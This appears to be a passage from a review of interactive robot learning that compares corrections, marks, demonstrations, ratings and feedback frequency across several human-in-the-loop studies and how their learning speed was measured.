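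The marks were useful when users couldn't repair a mistake. The robot sometimes knocked an object out of reach, twisted its gripper while pressing on something, or got into a position from which it couldn't carry out the user's command. With IWR, the robot would copy its own moves from such a failure, while CEILing let the user leave them out by pressing one button.

This also explains why less skilled users relied more on the marks. Their robots made more mistakes, and they were less able to correct the arm by steering it. The number of marks didn't itself predict success, though. Users who marked often may just have had more to mark, and Chisari and colleagues think the quality of the feedback mattered more.

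On a real robot arm, CEILing reached success rates of 78% to 98% on four tasks and was never worse than IWR or HG-DAgger. But users marked only 1% to 2% of steps as bad, so the marks may not account for much of its advantage there. The researchers didn't test marks alone on the arm because robots trained that way had done too badly in simulation to be safe.

### Six kinds of feedback from a simulated user

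Studies with real people can rarely compare more than a few signals. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used a program as the user and compared six:

- a rating from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour
- a choice between two stretches
- a demonstration
- a correction, meaning a better version of a given stretch
- a description, which gives a score to a group of similar situations and actions
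- a choice between two such groups

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback, then trained an agent on the model's predictions. All six kinds, including the corrections, therefore reached the agent as rewards rather than as direct changes to its policy. The feedback was also complete before the agent started learning, so the results apply only loosely to corrections in real time.

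The ten environments included simulated bodies that walk or swim, a robot arm and driving on a motorway. Descriptions and choices between described groups generally worked best, but demonstrations were best in Swimmer, where a jointed body swims through a fluid. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts that supplied it. In Swimmer and in Ant, which simulates a four-legged walker, the agents did much worse than ones trained on the true reward.

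Noise changed the order because it affected the signals differently. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the models trained on ratings and on choices between stretches became much less accurate as noise increased, while those trained on descriptions lost less accuracy. Moderate noise sometimes improved agents trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise stopped the model from learning too much from near-ties. A little noise will often reverse the preference if a correction raises a stretch's reward from 50 to 51, but hardly ever if the correction raises it to 80.

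A more accurate reward model didn't reliably produce a better agent. Agents in Ant were mediocre even though the model's predictions matched the true reward closely, while agents in Humanoid did almost as well as the expert with predictions that matched it poorly. Averaging all six models wasn't dependable either. It matched the best single kind of feedback in HalfCheetah but did no better than a typical one in Walker2d.

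Descriptions may not work as well when people provide them. The program grouped similar moments automatically and scored each group using the true reward. A person would have to judge how good a combination of joint angles and speeds was, which Metz and colleagues acknowledge would be difficult to arrange.

### How often to undo a mistake

The frequency of a correction can matter as much as its kind. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested an undo signal like the one in Sophie's Kitchen, but without a penalty. A simulated robot arm earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target. If a move took the hand further from the target, a simulated teacher could report a mistake, and the arm undid the move and tried another.

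The researchers varied the probability that the teacher checked a move, using 11 values from 0 to 0.99. They tested the arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with two or four moving joints, and an industrial KUKA arm with two, four or seven. They trained 20 agents for every combination and tested them without the teacher.

The table shows the arm's failure rate (how often it missed its target) minus that of an arm without a teacher, in percentage points. "Early" is the point at which the fastest-learning group still missed half its targets, and "best" compares the lowest failure rates reached during training. A dash means the difference wasn't statistically significant.

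| Arm | Early, checking 30% of moves | Early, checking 99% | Best, checking 30% | Best, checking 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, four joints | −33 | −50 | – | +3 |
| KUKA, two joints | – | +11 | −5 | −4 |
| KUKA, four joints | −24 | +23 | – | +2 |
| KUKA, seven joints | −32 | +21 | −6 | −2 |

Early on, almost constant correction worked best for the four-jointed NAO arm but made every version of the KUKA arm perform worse. Later the effects were smaller and sometimes reversed. The NAO arm ended up performing slightly worse with almost constant correction than with none, while the two-jointed and seven-jointed KUKA arms ended up performing slightly better.

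Harnack and colleagues suggest that the teacher can make the task too easy. If the teacher nearly always undoes the arm's wrong moves, the arm seldom ends up in a bad position and gets little practice at recovering from one. When it works alone, it overshoots the target and has no experience of what to do next. With too little correction, an untrained arm may hardly ever reach the target and so has few rewards to learn from. The balance between these problems changes as the arm's skill improves.

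The researchers measured how much easier the teacher made each task by having untrained arms attempt it with and without correction. The best early correction frequencies lowered the failure rate to between 78% and 95% of the rate without help. For example, if an untrained arm failed 80% of the time alone, the teacher should help just enough to lower that to between 62% and 76%. The number of joints was a poorer guide to the best frequency, since the two-jointed KUKA arm needed less early correction than the seven-jointed one.

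They also tried changing the frequency of correction during training. The two-jointed KUKA arm started without correction, then had half its moves checked, and finally almost all of them. It learned quickly at first and kept improving later, though its performance dropped briefly after each change. But the researchers chose this schedule after seeing how the fixed frequencies performed. They had also tuned the learning settings for arms without a teacher, which may have put frequent correction at a disadvantage.

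### What counts as fast

These tests measured learning speed in different ways, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

| Test | What it counted |
|---|---|
| Krening and Feigh | The user's training time, instructions, and the agent's steps per episode |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training time, instructions and steps per episode |
| *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* | Steps on which people gave a signal, but not how fast the agent learned |
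| Chisari and colleagues | Success after 100 attempts, minutes, and the share of steps corrected |
| Metz and colleagues | The agent's progress after 10,000 pieces of feedback |
| Harnack and colleagues | The robot's steps |

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even within one task. When Chisari and colleagues taught the real arm to pull out a plug, each method had 100 attempts:

| Method | Success rate | Minutes | Steps corrected |
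|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 74% | 39 | 14% |
| IWR | 78% | 33 | 5% |
| CEILing | 80% | 41 | 7%, plus 2% marked bad |

CEILing succeeded most often after an equal number of attempts, but it took the most time. IWR needed the fewest corrections. CEILing's lead was one extra success in 50 tests, so a user with limited time might reasonably prefer IWR here.

The number of steps is a particularly incomplete measure when a program plays the teacher, because it leaves out the effort that judging moves would take a person. On the four-jointed NAO arm, a teacher that checked 99% of moves cut early failures by 50 points, while one that checked 30% cut them by 33 and judged less than a third as many moves. A person with a fixed number of judgements might do better to spread them over more of the robot's practice.

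Counting signals has the opposite weakness, because a quick button press and a careful demonstration each count as one signal. *CueLearner* uses a simulated user to compare relative feedback, such as "more to the left", with good-or-bad feedback and demonstrations. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 relative signals cut training by about a third. Good-or-bad feedback needed five times as many signals for the same speed-up, and demonstrations did no better than relative feedback. For a four-legged robot walking to a goal, 50 to 100 demonstrated actions were enough, compared with at least 350 relative signals and about ten times as many good-or-bad ones.

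The researchers also gave 500 relative signals themselves in just under 40 minutes, or about five seconds per signal. At that rate, 350 signals take about 28 minutes. A hundred demonstrated actions would be quicker unless each took more than 17 seconds, so demonstrations probably also take less time in the walking task. The 10,000 pieces of feedback that Metz and colleagues used would take more than 13 hours at the same rate.

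In Mountain Car, the students who judged actions gave fewer signals, which the researchers interpret as lower engagement. Fewer signals can also be an improvement, if the agent needs less help because it has learned. Reporting the user's total time and the agent's final performance together would help to distinguish the two cases.

### Real users with several kinds of correction

Recent studies with real users tend to compare ways of learning from one kind of correction, as in the tests of Q-OIL, where people took over the controls whichever method they were using. The closest recent exception is Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*. Lay users taught a real robot arm by watching two movements at a time. One group could only say which they preferred, including both or neither. The other group could also:

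- mark a movement as one to follow or one to avoid
- demonstrate a movement by hand
- change the speed or the amount of exploration
- save a movement and return to it later

When the user marks a movement as one to follow, the program gives older movements less weight than usual in choosing what to try next. Suppose the user likes one movement in a new pair and dislikes the other. A movement they liked in the previous pair normally counts about 61% as much as the newly liked one. If the user marks the newly liked movement as one to follow, the earlier one counts about 8% as much, so the next attempts stay much closer to the marked movement.

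The group with all the options taught the robot more successfully than the preference-only group. It could demonstrate the right movement, reject wrong ones and reinforce good ones, so it had something from each of the three channels. Because it had them all at once, the comparison can't show which made the difference. For example, a lasting benefit from the save button would look the same as a benefit from demonstrations.

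*Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system that also combined several channels. Before training, users could set rewards for reaching subgoals. The robot then announced each action before taking it, and users could reject it or suggest another. After the action, they could rate it as good or bad. Twenty inexperienced people used the system for two robot tasks, and their input sped up learning even when some of it was wrong. After an initial phase, the robot could question advice that contradicted what it had learned, but some people refused to accept this, especially if they didn't understand the reason. In a master's thesis on a similar framework, Kircher found that advice worked better than feedback in most experiments with real people.

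No published experiment with real users appears to test direct policy change, negative rewards and positive reinforcement separately on the same task. Krening and Feigh compared advice with critique that combined praise and blame, so their results don't show which of the two did worse than advice. A test of all three methods would need separate groups for praise and blame, equal amounts of the user's time, a learning algorithm suited to each signal, and a final test without the user.
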